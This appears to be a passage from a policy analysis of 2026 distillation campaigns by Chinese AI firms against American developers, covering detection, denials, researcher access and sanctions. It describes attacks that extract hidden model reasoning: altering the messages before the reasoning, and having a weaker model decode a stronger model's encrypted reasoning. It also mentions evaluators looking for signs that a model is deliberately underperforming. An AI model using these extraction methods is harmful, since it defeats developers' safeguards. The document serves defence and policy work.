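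The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) in a joint advisory. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises the advisory. According to the Associated Press (2026), the agencies said the activity had begun by late 2024 and thought it "likely" that the Chinese government knew about it.

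Reuters' investigation in November is useful because it drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents rather than relying on the American companies' word. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. Alibaba's own researchers published a similar method in April 2025. The documents show that distillation from American models is common in China and that researchers often describe it openly, but they don't establish who ran the fraudulent accounts.

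### Why limits on single accounts fail

Anthropic's February figures work out at

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A programmer who lets an AI agent loose on a large project could get through that many without any thought of copying the model. Later campaigns look even less remarkable from the records of a single account:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
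| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 a day |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |
| Attempts on OpenAI's hidden reasoning, 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 a day |

The first row uses figures that Anthropic released earlier in the year, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports. Only Alibaba's busiest day would stand out, at one exchange every 100 seconds for 24 hours.

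A strict daily limit on each account wouldn't help much. Anthropic found one reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If the company allowed each account only 20 exchanges a day, that network could still make 400,000 a day and reach 16 million in 40 days, while many paying customers would reach their limit before midday.

The developer has to look for what the accounts have in common. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Similar prompts can also link accounts. A request to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Once investigators have grouped the accounts by payment card, network address and wording, the company can ban the whole group at once, because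 the operator replaces accounts that are banned one at a time.

Linking accounts may identify a reseller without showing which of its customers is copying the model. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### Denials and missing evidence

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the claims "lack any actual evidence", have no legal basis and amount to a double standard because, it says, many American companies have distilled Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in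 Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's improvement and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA. Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters' questions about its published research.

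Anthropic says the technical details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it traced DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It hasn't published the records behind those claims. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of accounts to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence and declined to say more "for security reasons".

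This secrecy is sensible because an operator who learns that shared payment cards exposed the accounts will use different cards next time. But it leaves the public, like readers of a redacted safety report, unable to see all the evidence. An independent reviewer with access to the account records could help, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. The federal advisory somewhat supports the companies' claims, though outsiders can't tell how far the agencies relied on the companies' own data.

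It is even less clear how much the copying helped. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours strong government action but concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The White House has said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

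The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained from them. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, but most were used to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. The record also doesn't show that Beijing ordered the campaigns. Reuters found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation for industry but contain no instruction to distil American models.

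### What the defences cost safety researchers

Several defences against copying also make it harder to check whether a model is safe. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training a rival model but also less useful to an evaluator looking for a single sentence about being tested or deliberately underperforming.

With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a longer conversation. Attackers make such changes to trick the model into revealing that reasoning, but safety researchers make similar ones to test whether a model would have behaved differently in slightly different circumstances.

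Account checks can also disrupt safety testing. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programmes in February because fraudsters were exploiting them. A safety test can look like distillation because both may involve thousands of similar prompts about one narrow ability. An evaluator with no contact at the company could lose its account halfway through a test and struggle to prove that it wasn't copying the model.

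Developers who shut out outsiders also lose their help in finding flaws. In early July, independent researchers found a weakness in how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' reasoning. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The researchers reported the flaw privately, and the attack stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report.

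The best remedy is probably separate access for vetted researchers. Anthropic argues similarly that, in advanced biology, a filter can't reliably distinguish a drug designer from a poisoner and only programmes for trusted users are safe. For safety research, the developer could verify a researcher's identity and employer and forbid training on the output. The researcher could then read the model's full reasoning on the developer's machines and take away counts and short excerpts.

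Such a programme can be small. An evaluator needs 3,000 trials to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, which is roughly one five-thousandth of the exchanges in the February campaigns, so even a generous limit for researchers would be too low for industrial copying. Small-scale copying would still be possible, since the Shanghai researchers used only about 5,000 answers, and the programme would have to rely on the contract and the supervised machines to deal with it.

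Someone other than the developer should decide who qualifies, or at least hear appeals, because a company could otherwise exclude its critics, citing security as the reason. A national AI safety institute could fill this role for researchers in its own country.

### From the first alert to a request for sanctions

A developer that discovers a campaign should save the evidence before it bans anyone. It needs the prompts and answers, their times, network addresses, sign-up details, payments, and the terms each account accepted. Many companies delete conversations on a schedule, so the developer has to suspend deletion for the suspect accounts. Watching a live campaign for a few days produces a better record, as it did with MiniMax, but the copier keeps collecting answers meanwhile.

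The developer can then report the campaign to the FBI, which can seek a court order for records held by American cloud and payment companies. Its report should separate clear offences, such as the use of stolen cards, from the claim that the model's answers were trade secrets. The House China committee has recommended sending distillation cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. An indictment of someone in China would be hard to enforce, but the report gives officials facts they may need for sanctions.

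The government may also know things that the developer doesn't. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, the administration promised to tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors behind these campaigns, help companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The administration didn't name any companies or commit to a penalty. The September advisory provided some of what the memo offered.

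Rival developers often hold useful evidence, because one network of fake accounts may be attacking several companies. Anthropic used information from other companies to confirm some of its February findings. But American antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and Bloomberg reported in April that developers were sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what the law allowed.

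A Just Security article argues that sharing narrow security information would probably be lawful under the "rule of reason", by which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Company lawyers would still have to assess each exchange. A list of fraudulent payment cards is much safer to share than prices or plans for new products, and an agreement to refuse the same customers would be riskier than either. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law shouldn't obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked them for a similar statement on distillation.

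Congress wrote the 2014 position into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also protects companies from lawsuits and regulatory penalties when they share threat information with the government. It is less clear whether the Act covers a campaign in which people open accounts and ask questions without breaking into anything. An article in Just Security recommends that Congress explicitly protect the sharing of information about AI security risks.

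The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that Congress extended it to 11 December in a temporary spending measure, so on 5 December it had six days left. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew it until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Another temporary spending measure looks inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, but it would extend the Act only if Congress included the extension in it. Companies should check the law's status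 before they rely on it.

### Entity List and sanctions

A developer can supply evidence of theft, but only the government can impose the stronger measures. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction. Just Security proposes an exception for discussions of AI safety, so that a listing doesn't accidentally end them.

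Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that Entity List designations and sanctions "will be on the table". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November. The best known, Megaspeed, faced allegations about restricted chips, not distillation.

The president can go further under a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, by declaring a national emergency and freezing a company's American assets. Just Security recommends starting with narrower steps, such as barring American cloud companies from renting training computers to listed developers and freezing the assets of people who run the fake accounts. Full sanctions would follow only if the copying continued, and they could create legal problems for American companies that have built products on Chinese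 models.

Congress also passed the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions on foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. To use the act, the government would first have to argue that a model's answers are trade secrets, and no court has settled whether they are. The government would not have to make this argument to use the emergency powers.

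Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give officials 180 days to identify the companies behind such attacks and the networks that supply their accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers, a committee would vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could impose sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, but it hasn't become law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it isn't among the China measures that Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December as candidates for inclusion. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

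### Do these measures deter?

The argument for sanctions is that a Chinese developer currently risks little by copying, since it can buy new accounts to replace any it loses. Just Security says the threat of sanctions could change this, and that leaving them to the president's discretion gives Washington leverage. The pressure may be having an effect. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised copying begins.

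In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) expects little from information sharing and diplomatic protests, which he compares to twenty years of ineffective responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. He calls the measures reasonable but thinks the technology is too valuable for Chinese developers to give up. He considers restricting their access to advanced chips the best tool.

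Events since April mostly support him. Anthropic attributed more than nine times as many exchanges to Alibaba in the three months after NSTM-4 as it had to all three companies in February, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic says Zhipu still ran a campaign in June and July 2026. The listing didn't stop Zhipu from getting accounts, and it left Washington with fewer penalties to threaten the company with.

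Technical defences have had a clearer effect, at least for the company that uses them. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Good defences at one developer may therefore just lead the copier to target a competitor, which is a reason for rivals to share what they know.

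Chip restrictions and efforts against distillation seem to affect different parts of Chinese developers' work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that efforts against distillation would probably hurt some Chinese developers sooner, because they use other models' answers to refine intermediate releases. Limits on rented computing power would have a major effect on the large training runs behind their flagship models. The two policies could therefore reinforce each other, although China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, for which the United States has few substitutes.

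Even if a threat succeeded, Washington would struggle to verify that developers had stopped. Just Security proposes easing the pressure on those that make "verifiable commitments" to stop. American companies could watch for suspicious traffic, but they wouldn't see transcripts that a Chinese developer had bought from a reseller. To prove that it hadn't trained on Claude's answers, the developer would have to let someone inspect its training data, and American developers are reluctant to show theirs.
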